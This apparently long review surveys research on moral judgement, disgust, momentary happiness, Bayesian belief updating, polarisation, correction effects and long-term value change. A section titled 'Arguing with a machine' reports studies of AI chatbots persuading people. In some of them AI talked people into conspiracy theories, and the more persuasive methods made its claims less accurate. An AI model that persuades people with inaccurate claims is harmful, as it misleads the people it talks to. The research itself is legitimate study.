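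Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role. Most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but wouldn't push someone off a footbridge to stop it. In Greene's two-process account, the thought of pushing sets off an automatic emotional reaction against it, while counting the lives takes slower, controlled reasoning. The judgement depends on which prevails. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with damage to the same brain region as the Iowa patients were unusually willing to endorse such killings. But counting lives doesn't always need slow thought. In experiments by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019), people whose final answer was to save the greater number had often given the same answer when they first had to respond at once.

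Other researchers reply to Haidt that people who condemn something disgusting may be responding to harm. In 2011, Edward Royzman, Geoffrey Goodwin and Robert Leeman gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's judgements depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. This does not prove that beliefs about harm came first, because people may also come to believe whatever supports their feelings. An experiment by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) is better evidence that reasons can change a judgement. People judged the incest story less harshly after a strong argument in its defence than after a weak one, if they had time to think.

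The most direct way to test whether a feeling causes moral judgements is to arouse it with something morally irrelevant. Researchers have hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often", sprayed a foul smell in the room, seated people at filthy desks and given them bitter drinks. Several of the early studies found that disgusted people condemned wrongdoing more severely.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 such experiments, published and unpublished, with about 5,100 participants. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.19). If judgements follow a bell curve, about 54% of disgusted people were harsher than the average person in the comparison group. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin added estimates of the results missing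 from the published literature, the published effect fell to −0.01.

Tastes and smells had shown the largest effect, but 11 laboratories repeated the bitter-drink experiment and found that the drink made no difference to people's judgements.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that any passing disgust makes people harsher moral judges. They are weaker evidence against Haidt, whose main claim concerns feelings that the act itself arouses. The moralization study of students and meat also concerned integral disgust, so its finding still stands. But Landy and Goodwin regard the experiments on incidental disgust as arguably the best evidence that emotion largely drives moral judgement, and the remaining evidence is weaker. For example, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data on 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between being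 easily disgusted and judging harshly. That correlation may arise because strict people notice more to be disgusted by, or because political conservatism goes with both.

### An equation for momentary happiness

Happiness is easier to model than disgust, because researchers can change it in small, measurable steps by paying people. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. The following equation, in slightly simplified notation, described their ratings best:

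happiness = w0 + w1 × CR + w2 × EV + w3 × RPE

Here w0 is a person's baseline, CR is the certain amounts they accepted, and EV is the expected value of the gambles they took. RPE is the reward prediction error, which is how far a gamble's result was above or below its expected value. CR, EV and RPE are each summed over past choices. An event's influence is multiplied by a factor that averaged 0.61 with each later choice, so £1 won five choices ago has about 8% of its original effect.

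Suppose w2 is 5, w3 is 8 and someone takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing, which has an expected value of £1. If they win, the prediction error is +£1 and their happiness rises by 5 + 8 = 13 points on a scale of 100. If they lose, it changes by 5 − 8 = −3 points. For a single gamble, the last two terms also rearrange to

w3 × reward − (w3 − w2) × EV

In the experiment, w3 was larger than w2, so the same reward made people less happy when they had expected more. This may be why they were no happier at the end of the task, even though they had gained money.

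The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings, on average. This overstates how well it predicts, since the researchers fitted the weights to the same ratings. When they used the average weights from this experiment to predict the ratings in three others, the median share explained was at least 23%. The basic pattern also appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT, a group that records replications, lists *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a replication with a plan fixed in advance, as having mostly confirmed the pattern.

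Researchers are less sure which kind of surprise affects happiness. In the original game, a surprising win also meant more money than expected. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) varied the size of a prize independently of the chance of winning it, so that only the chance was worth learning about. Happiness depended on how surprising the win or loss was, not on the size of the prize.

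The equation explains how outcomes affect happiness, but not how happiness affects choices. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood in turn affects how good the next reward seems. An animal that finds unexpected fruit on several trees has evidence that fruit is becoming more plentiful everywhere. If its good mood makes the next fruit seem even better, it will raise its expectations of all the trees faster than if it learned about each one separately.

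The drawback is that people can learn the wrong value for something they encounter in an unusual mood. Suppose a slot machine pays 10 points on average, but a player in a good mood experiences this as 12. She comes to expect 12, so the machine disappoints her when her mood returns to normal. The experiment that Eldar and his co-authors cite fits the first part of this example, in which mood distorts the value a person learns. People played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid about equally well. When they later chose between the sets, winners preferred the second and losers preferred the first, apparently because of their mood while playing the second set. However, this happened only among people who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, a group of 28 winners and 28 losers.

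### Why fear still has no equation

No agreed model yet predicts how far a named emotion, such as fear, will shift a person's choices. Lerner and colleagues' general model is a diagram showing which factors influence which, but not by how much. The mood equations quantify effects, but they represent mood only on a scale from unhappy to happy. They would therefore give the same prediction for a frightened person and an angry person who were equally unhappy, though Lerner and Keltner found that frightened and angry people judge risks differently.

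Choices show too little about how an emotion affects a decision. An even chance of winning £20 is worth £10 on average. If anxiety makes that chance feel like 40% to Nora, the gamble seems worth £8. If anxiety instead makes £20 feel like £16, the gamble also seems worth £8. Asking her to estimate the odds could separate these two explanations, but most experiments record only a choice or a rating. Anxiety could also make her choose more erratically, which looks the same as a weaker preference under the logistic choice rule.

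Psychologists disagree about what fear is. Paul Ekman and others hold that fear, anger and a few other emotions are distinct evolved responses, each with its own typical expression and bodily changes. If they are right, a model could reasonably include a fixed effect of fear. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs each episode of emotion from general ingredients, including bodily sensations and learned concepts, so one person's fear of a spider may have little in common with another's fear of losing a job. In 2018, Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues pooled 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar measures and found no pattern that reliably distinguished one emotion from the others. If Barrett is right, "the effect of fear on risk-taking" is an average over different states, and it will vary with how the experimenter frightened people.

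One way around the dispute is to model appraisals instead of named emotions. Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton showed in 2001 that this is feasible by varying people's sense of certainty independently of their emotion. People who felt certain relied more on shortcuts, such as trusting an expert without examining the argument. To build a model of choice from this, researchers would still have to measure how much a given change in certainty alters the odds a person perceives or the weight they give to each consideration, and whether this effect differs between people, as the slot-machine experiment suggests.

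## When evidence and argument change a belief

Bayes' rule is an equation for how far evidence should shift a person's estimate of the odds, though psychologists have no equation for how far fear does shift it. The rule is the usual standard for judging whether people respond sensibly to what they learn.

### A worked update

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and his doctor thinks disease 1 is 60% likely. A test comes back positive for 90% of people with disease 1 and 10% of people with disease 2. Bayes' rule can be written as

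odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the patient has disease 1, divided by its probability if he has disease 2. For a positive test it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The doctor's odds were 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by 9 gives 13.5, which is a probability of 93%.

A colleague who thought disease 1 was 40% likely would raise that estimate to 86%. The test would narrow the gap between the two doctors from 20 percentage points to 7. A second positive test would narrow it to about one point, as long as the tests err independently.

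These two doctors can't move in opposite directions, because a likelihood ratio above 1 raises everyone's odds and one below 1 lowers them. People who move apart after seeing the same evidence therefore look irrational, and in 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper seemed to find people doing this. The researchers had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two made-up studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters said they believed in deterrence more strongly, and opponents said they believed in it less.

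### How good reasoning can drive two people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that the doctors have to agree about what the test means. They give the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

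The same can happen with the death penalty. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that it deters crime, and also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't deter crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it does. They agree that when the experts are right, 90% of studies get the right answer, and that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes the results no better than a coin toss.

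Alice and Bob now read one study against deterrence and one in favour. If the experts are wrong, the chance of getting these two results is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the experts are right, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Alice thinks the experts are probably wrong if the death penalty works and probably right if it doesn't, so for her the chance of this evidence is

if the death penalty deters: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218

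if it does not: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

Her likelihood ratio is 0.218/0.122, or about 1.8, which raises her belief in deterrence from 80% to 88%. Bob's figures are reversed, so his belief falls from 20% to 12%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly and are now more certain.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment don't rule out that people reasoned this way. To test whether people can reason like this, they gave 417 people a medical puzzle in which they controlled the background assumptions. A patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results.

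For some people, one result pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest. The result for the rarest disease was probably a false alarm, so these people should have become surer of their first answer. Others saw results that should have made them less sure, and a control group saw results that should have made no difference. In both of the other groups, more people changed their confidence in the right direction than in the control group, but many did not. Among those who should have become surer, 43% did when they first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. Without that question, the most common response was to become less sure. The researchers call these findings qualified support, which seems fair.

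Predictable shifts in belief raise a further objection to using this argument to excuse polarisation in general. Before Alice reads anything, she can calculate that two favourable studies would take her to 96%, two unfavourable ones to 54%, and a split to 88%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these average exactly 80%, her current confidence. On the standard theory, she can never expect evidence to make her more confident on average. Yet a student leaving for a very left-wing university may well predict that she will be further left in four years. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that any such predictable shift is irrational under the standard theory, whatever people's background beliefs. He thinks these shifts can be rational, so he rejects part of the theory.

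An observer cannot easily tell whether someone is refusing to follow the evidence. A man who reads a damning report on processed meat and still believes sausages are harmless may be stubborn. He may also think that the people who write such reports would have found harm whatever the truth was, in which case his likelihood ratio is 1 and he is right not to change his mind. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask him, before he read the report, what he would expect it to say if he were wrong.

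### What else might hold a belief in place

The traditional explanation for stubbornness is motivated reasoning, in which people evaluate evidence to reach the conclusion they want. In a 1992 experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken, people read one study that linked coffee to a disease and another that found no link. People who didn't drink coffee came to believe in the link more strongly, while heavy coffee drinkers did not change their minds. The experiment can't separate motive from background belief, because the heavy drinkers had a reason to want coffee to be safe but might also have started with different assumptions about coffee research.

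*Why and When Beliefs Change* gives an economic account in which a person compares the total value of the old belief with that of the new one. Suppose being right about whether pigs suffer is worth 4 to a pig farmer, and believing that they hardly suffer gives him peace of mind worth 6. The evidence makes it 80% likely that they do suffer. Believing this is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to him, while the old belief is worth 0.2 × 4 + 6 = 6.8, so he keeps it. Once he sells the farm, his peace of mind depends less on the question, so the comfort of the old belief is worth only 1. That belief is now worth 0.2 × 4 + 1 = 1.8, which is less than 3.2, so he changes his mind.

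If the economic account is right, offering him another job would help change his mind, whereas a Bayesian would try to change what he thinks the evidence means. Researchers can test the economic account by changing the payoffs directly. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually differ, and also for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between the parties' answers shrank sharply. But some of these people may have known the right answer all along, in which case the money changed what they said but not what they believed. Like the theory that tastes never change, the economic account can also fit almost anything if researchers can't observe the payoffs.

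Beliefs may also keep each other from changing. Suppose Nora's brother believes that pigs hardly suffer. He also believes that eating meat is natural and that their grandfather, who kept pigs, was a kind man, and each of these beliefs supports the first with a strength of 1. New evidence counts against it with a strength of 1.5. The total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is still positive, so he keeps his belief. Some years later he stops believing that eating meat is natural, and this change now counts against his belief about pigs with a strength of 1. The total becomes −1 + 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, and he accepts evidence that he had dismissed for years. Models of this type can therefore explain why a belief resists argument for a long time and then changes suddenly.

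Jonas Dalege and Tamara van der Does tested a belief network model in 2022 on Americans' views of childhood vaccines and genetically modified food. People whose beliefs fitted together badly were more likely to change them later, as the model predicts. Careless answers might produce some of this pattern, since someone who answers erratically will seem both to hold conflicting beliefs and to change them.

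### Knowing that millions disagree

People often keep a belief even though they know that millions of others reject it. Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo, in *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025), sort the reasons into four "paths to persistence":

- People think that those who disagree are ignorant, biased or less intelligent (the informational path).
- They think the question is a matter of opinion, or that nobody can know the answer (the ontological path).
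- They expect that changing their mind would harm them or their relationships (the functional path).
- They never put in the mental effort that an update would take (the computational path).

This scheme fits most of the accounts above. Someone on either of the first two paths sees other people's opinions as poor evidence, and if they are right, they should ignore those opinions under Bayes' rule. The functional path concerns the payoffs of a belief, and someone on the computational path has not done the calculation.

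Oktar and Lombrozo tested the scheme on 1,250 Americans and 96 issues from science, politics, morality and religion, including whether eating meat is always immoral. People gave their own view, guessed how many Americans disagreed with them, and then saw the figure from a real opinion poll. Most had guessed far too low. Even so, they said the disagreement made them question their view in only about one case in eight, though they changed their answer in about one in four. Some of those changes are probably random variation in how people answer. In a similar study with 813 people, participants reported that the disagreement changed nothing in 74% of responses, made them neutral in 13%, brought them closer to the other side in 7% and pushed them further away in 5%.

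How much people endorsed each path helped predict whether they persisted, and was also correlated with how willing they were to be friends with people who disagreed. However, the researchers did not assign people to paths, so someone may have kept a belief for other reasons and then decided that its opponents were ignorant. American liberals and conservatives also seem to use different paths. In *Ideological Differences in Paths to Persistence*, a study of 2,000 Americans and 12 controversies, the two groups persisted at similar rates, but conservatives more often said that the issue was subjective or unknowable.

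An opinion poll gives people little evidence, because it shows that others disagree but not why. People might well keep their view after seeing a poll and still be persuaded by a good argument.

### Do corrections backfire?

For some years, many psychologists and journalists thought that good arguments could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported an experiment in which students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions also cited an official report that there had been none. Conservatives who read this correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. This became known as the backfire effect, and if it were common, there would be little point in correcting people about politics.

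Backfire turned out to be uncommon. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing divisive subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. In 2019 they reported that none of the corrections had backfired. Nyhan and Reifler's original study had only 130 participants in its first experiment, and even fewer of them were conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler took the new results seriously and joined Wood and Porter in testing corrections of false claims by Donald Trump. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they supported him about as much as before.

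Lord, Ross and Lepper's death-penalty experiment has a similar history. They asked people how much their beliefs had changed, which works only if people notice and report this correctly. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large experiments, on the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage, in which they randomly assigned people to read different evidence and compared their views afterwards. Both sides tended to move towards the evidence they had read. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock reports the same pattern across many other survey experiments, with liberals and conservatives, or supporters and opponents, moving in the same direction and by roughly the same amount.

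This is how the two doctors behaved, and it suggests that opponents usually agree about which side a piece of evidence favours. It doesn't show that they move as far as they should. If two groups 40 points apart both move 3 points in the same direction, the gap stays at 40 points, and someone who watches only the gap will think that neither group changed its view.

The strength of the evidence matters as well. Between 2019 and 2021, the psychologist Stephanie Anglin and her students repeated the conflicting-studies design with capital punishment, gun control and violent video games. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges, where she teaches, the shift produced by strong evidence in many cases persisted the next day. Even that short persistence makes it less likely that people were only being agreeable to the experimenter.

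People with strong views may be an exception. Jern and colleagues describe two experiments, one on the Kennedy assassination and one on eight political issues, in which people who started out with strong beliefs moved apart after reading both sides, while people with weak beliefs did not. One possible reason is that people with strong views are worse at recognising their own mistakes, even outside politics. In 2018, Max Rollwage, Raymond Dolan and Stephen Fleming had people judge patterns of dots and then gave them extra evidence after they had chosen. People with radical political beliefs, on the left or the right, were somewhat worse at telling when they had chosen wrongly, and made less use of the extra evidence. This is only a modest correlation, but motivated reasoning of the usual kind can't explain it, because the dots had nothing to do with politics.

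### Arguing with a machine

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same message, although people believe things for different reasons. A message that rebuts someone else's reasons will do little to change a person's mind, and researchers learn little from its failure about whether that person would respond to evidence. AI chatbots have let researchers avoid this problem, because a chatbot can reply to whatever each person says.

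In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then had them discuss it with GPT-4 over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy needs such as feeling special or belonging to a group, and that facts would not change their minds.

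But the experiment did not show that the facts were responsible. People might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or softened their views because it was polite and let them talk. The measurement could also have been at fault. The statement that people rated often included the evidence they had cited, so a lower rating could have meant that they doubted the evidence but still believed the theory.

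*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one component at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory.

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Did the effect shrink substantially? |
|---|---|---|
| People think the AI is neutral | Told them it would try to change their mind | No |
| The exchange feels friendly | Presented it as a debate | No |
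| The AI uses persuasive technique | Told it to inform, not persuade | No |
| Long replies wear people down | Roughly halved their length | No |
| Back-and-forth conversation | Sent a single tailored message | No |
| The way belief was measured | Left people's own evidence out of the statement, or asked for the rating earlier | No |
| Facts and arguments | Told the AI to persuade without them | Yes |

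This is much better evidence of cause than most studies of changing minds provide, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed with it. The result also makes it less likely that people lowered their ratings to please the experimenters, because the AI without facts still told people that their theory was false, so they knew just as well what answer was expected.

The experiments can't tell us whether people need new information or mainly need someone to show them where their reasoning fails, because the instruction to avoid facts also ruled out counterarguments and reasoning. An AI that insists a theory is false and won't say why may also strike people as evasive, which would make it less persuasive for a different reason. The researchers did not try to separate these explanations. "Facts" also means whatever the AI presented as facts. Other experiments have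 used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories, so responding to evidence doesn't protect people from false evidence.

If information is what matters, a person who could supply as much of it as an AI should persuade just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. AI systems and people tried to persuade members of the British public on ten policy questions in text chats lasting about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

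Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to an ordinary person raised agreement with the policy by 4.7 points out of 100, talking to a tournament winner by 7.2 and talking to a debater by 8.3. Talking to an AI raised it by 4.6 points more than talking to a debater. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

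The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In a second study, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This suggests that much of the advantage came from how much the AI could say in the time, rather than from better judgement about what to say.

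Some results fit less well. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. Halving the length of the AI's replies made little difference to its effect on conspiracy beliefs, whereas cutting them by five-sixths and slowing them down made a considerable difference to its effect on policy views. Perhaps half of a long reply is still enough to rebut a weak theory, while a policy question has many more considerations on each side. Or speed may matter on its own, since Hackenburg and colleagues changed both length and speed at once.

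These experiments also measured different things. A conspiracy theory is a belief, but agreement with a policy is closer to a preference. As with Nora's lunches, new information can change a preference without changing the weights behind it, so the large effects of AI don't show that anyone came to care about different things. The effects can extend to behaviour, though. In the last of the four studies, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

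In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. A person who updates sensibly on what they hear will go wrong if they trust the source too much, and researchers can't tell from how far a person's belief moved whether it should have moved.

### Reconsidering a moral judgement

People often make moral arguments by pointing out that two of someone's judgements conflict, without offering new facts. For example, someone might ask Nora why she eats other animals but wouldn't eat a dog. In 2015 Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel found that a single dilemma could weaken people's agreement with a moral principle, although Haidt's view that people mostly find their moral reasons after the fact might suggest that such arguments achieve little. After reading a dilemma in which nearly everyone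 thinks it wrong to do what would save the most lives, people agreed less with the principle that one should always save the most lives. The change lasted at least several hours.

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a larger test of whether people sort out such conflicts by themselves. In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person would judge them alike. People judged them differently in 62% of the pairs. They then judged all the cases again. Some saw the cases one at a time, as before, while others saw each pair side by side. The rest also saw each pair side by side, but the researchers first showed them their original answers and asked whether these were consistent.

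Of the pairs that people had judged inconsistently, they narrowed the difference between the two answers in 63% the second time and made 46% fully consistent. The difference stayed the same in 30% and widened in 7%. Looking only at the inconsistent pairs exaggerates the improvement, because two answers that differed through response noise would often match on a second try anyway. Adding up the differences over all five pairs avoids this, because the total also counts pairs that started consistent and got worse. This total score, which ran from 0 to 25, fell on average from 5.16 to 3.16, whereas constant noise would have left the average unchanged.

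Seeing the cases side by side helped more than seeing them separately. Both groups began at about 5.1, and the score fell to 3.0 for people who saw the cases side by side and to 3.7 for those who saw them separately. Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, the layout must have caused the difference. It may have worked by making the conflict visible, or by leading people to think the researchers wanted matching answers. If the second explanation were the main one, asking people outright about their consistency should have clearly lowered the score further. The score fell somewhat more among people who were asked, but the difference could have been chance, so this is only weak evidence against the second explanation.

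People who admitted that their answers were inconsistent were more likely to make them consistent, but some left them as they were, and some who never acknowledged an inconsistency fixed it anyway. Consistency also does not show that a judgement has improved. Someone who condemns eating dogs but not pigs can become consistent by giving up pork or by deciding that eating dogs is also acceptable.

Other people may be better placed to find the conflict. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, ran two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, chosen to represent the British population. In both, people spotted inconsistency more readily in someone else's judgements than in their own. Nora might therefore not notice for years that she treats dogs and pigs differently, until a colleague points it out.

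## How values shift over years

The experiments on argument and evidence followed people for a couple of months at most. Values mostly take longer to change, so researchers have to ask the same people the same questions for years, using an agreed list of values.

### Schwartz's ten values

Most researchers use the list that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He arranged ten values in a circle, so that neighbours support each other and opposites conflict. For example, people who care a lot about excitement tend to care less about tradition. The ten values fall into four groups:

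| Group | Values | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | to explore, create and take risks |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | to keep life safe and predictable |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | to gain a strong position in society |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | to care for others, including strangers |

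Hedonism borders on self-enhancement, and some researchers count it there.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Value Questionnaire is easier to answer. It describes imaginary people, such as someone who badly wants to be successful, and respondents say how much each one resembles them.

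Some people rate everything highly, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. If Nora rates security 5 and her ratings average 4.2, her adjusted score for security is +0.8. Each person's adjusted scores add up to zero, so Nora's score for security can rise just because other values have come to matter less to her.

### Two kinds of stability

Suppose three friends rate the importance of achievement at 2, 3 and 4. If each rating rises by 1 over ten years, the average rises but the friends keep their order, so rank-order stability is perfect. If the first and third friends swap ratings instead, the order reverses and the average stays the same. A study that reports only the average or only rank-order stability can miss a large change.

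Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people who answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. Rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their position relative to others, averaged 0.44 over the twelve years. It was lowest among Millennials, at 0.34, and highest among baby boomers, at 0.47.

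Much of the gap between a correlation of 0.44 and a perfect one is response noise. Surveys only one year apart correlated at about 0.54, and people's values can hardly have changed that much in a year. The method used earlier for the American election interviews can separate noise from real change. If R is the reliability of the answers and s is the stability of people's real values from one year to the next, then R × s = 0.54 and R × s¹² = 0.44. This gives a reliability of about 0.55 and a yearly stability of about 0.98, so people's real values would correlate at about 0.8 over the twelve years. The estimate is crude because it assumes that values drift at a steady rate, but it suggests that most adults kept roughly the same position relative to others, while some moved a good deal.

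Smallenbroek and his co-authors followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from their late twenties to their mid-forties. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance they gave to conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, an increase of about 0.4 standard deviations. Average self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 points, and self-enhancement fell by about the same amount. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered.

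The researchers attribute around 45% of the variation in scores to change within people, but that share must also include response noise. Steady trends over time accounted for no more than 5.5% of the variation.

Peace activists are an unusual group, so the researchers also analysed a representative German panel of 19,566 people covering 26 years. Conservation and self-transcendence again rose with age and self-enhancement fell, with the clearest changes before 40. But the panel measured conservation by asking people how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, so part of the rise may reflect people settling down rather than becoming more attached to tradition.

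### Growing older or being born later

A survey done in a single year can't show whether older people differ from younger ones because of their age or because of when they were born. The Dutch study can partly separate these explanations because it followed the same people over time. The answer differs from one value to another.

In 2008, Dutch Millennials, then aged 16 to 28, scored about 0.98 points higher on stimulation than Dutch people born between 1925 and 1945. The researchers estimate that this gap narrowed by about 0.65 points over the next twelve years, so most of it seems to have come from age. Millennials also scored 0.55 points higher on hedonism, but no generation's hedonism score changed over the period, so that difference looks generational. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compares people aged 18 to 75, found that hedonism declined continuously with age. The Dutch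 evidence suggests that this decline reflects differences between generations rather than people losing interest in pleasure as they get older.

Only 106 participants were Millennials, and the researchers measured stimulation with a single item, "an exciting life". They also kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel. Their finding that power lost importance among Millennials is less secure than the rest. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) later developed valid measures of eight of Schwartz's values from the same questionnaire, but not of power.

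### Do adults change at all?

Some sociologists think that people acquire lasting dispositions when young and hardly change them afterwards. Others think that people keep revising their views as they meet new people and events. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned these ideas into two models:

settled dispositions: answer = fixed disposition + temporary influence

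active updating: answer = previous answer + new influence

Suppose a woman says in 2006, 2008 and 2010 whether a working mother can be as close to her children as one who stays at home. If her disposition is settled, her answers in 2006 and 2008 are equally good guides to the one in 2010, because each is the same disposition plus some passing influence. If she updates, the 2008 answer already contains whatever the 2006 answer could contribute, so only the later one helps. Kiley and Vaisey tested this by estimating

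third answer = a + b × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here a is a constant, b measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. If people have settled dispositions, φ is 0.5, and active updating moves it towards 1.

They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Between 2006 and 2014, it interviewed panels of people three times each over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 questions, and for most of the rest, φ was only slightly above 0.5.

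Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled dispositions, about 129 should have kept their new answer in the third interview, because someone with a settled disposition who has answered "yes" once and "no" once is equally likely to give either answer next. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change.

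This estimate is probably too low. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 were wavering, half of the waverers would have kept the new answer, making 147 in all. So the result fits 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample, over two years. At the same rate, up to one person in six would change over twenty years.

The test also has limits, which Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5. If everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, the shift appears in the constant a, not in φ. Most of the questions are about attitudes and habits, so the results do not directly show how stable Schwartz's values are.

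Lasting change was more common for things that other people or institutions help to maintain, like churchgoing and party membership. Someone who joins a church makes friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going. Age made a consistent difference for only 22 questions, and on most of those, younger people updated more. For general political outlook and trust in other people, signs of updating disappeared after age 30.

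### How Americans came to accept same-sex marriage

Public opinion can change a great deal even if no individual changes their mind, because young people replace those who die. In 1988, about 11% of Americans in the General Social Survey agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2010, 46% did.

Suppose young people replace 2% of the adult population every year, and support is 40 percentage points higher among them than among the people they replace. Support would then rise by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points a year, or about 18 points in 22 years. The actual rise was 35 points, so even this large generation gap would explain only about half of it. Dawn Baunach's 2012 analysis of the survey also attributed most of the rise to people changing their minds.

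Kiley and Vaisey's panels also support this, since all six of their questions about gay rights showed updating. The researchers suggest that people were unusually open to persuasion because the issue was so prominent and because political leaders, including Barack Obama, were changing their positions too. Americans also became more favourable to legal marijuana, but the panels showed little updating on that question, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute the change mainly to new generations. The conclusion about marijuana is less certain than the one about gay rights, because their test could have missed a general shift in one direction.

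Someone who comes to support same-sex marriage has changed a preference about the law, but may not have changed their values. They may always have cared about fairness and only recently begun to think it applies to same-sex marriage.

Other researchers think the case for settled dispositions rests too much on short studies. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and points to growing evidence of change after major life transitions. *Adult belief change* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of *Political Psychology*, claims "robust evidence for changing beliefs well into adulthood", but says earlier studies explain little about how, for whom and when beliefs change. *Why do adults change their beliefs?*, the programme of a research group at the Dutch institute NIAS, adds that some recent shifts, such as disillusionment with politics,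 have been too fast for generational turnover to explain.

These claims are compatible with most of what Kiley and Vaisey found. If 1% or 2% of people make a lasting change on a given question every two years, a short panel will mostly show stability and a long one will show change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two sides disagree because they asked whether adults change when they should have asked how much.

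### What might cause the change

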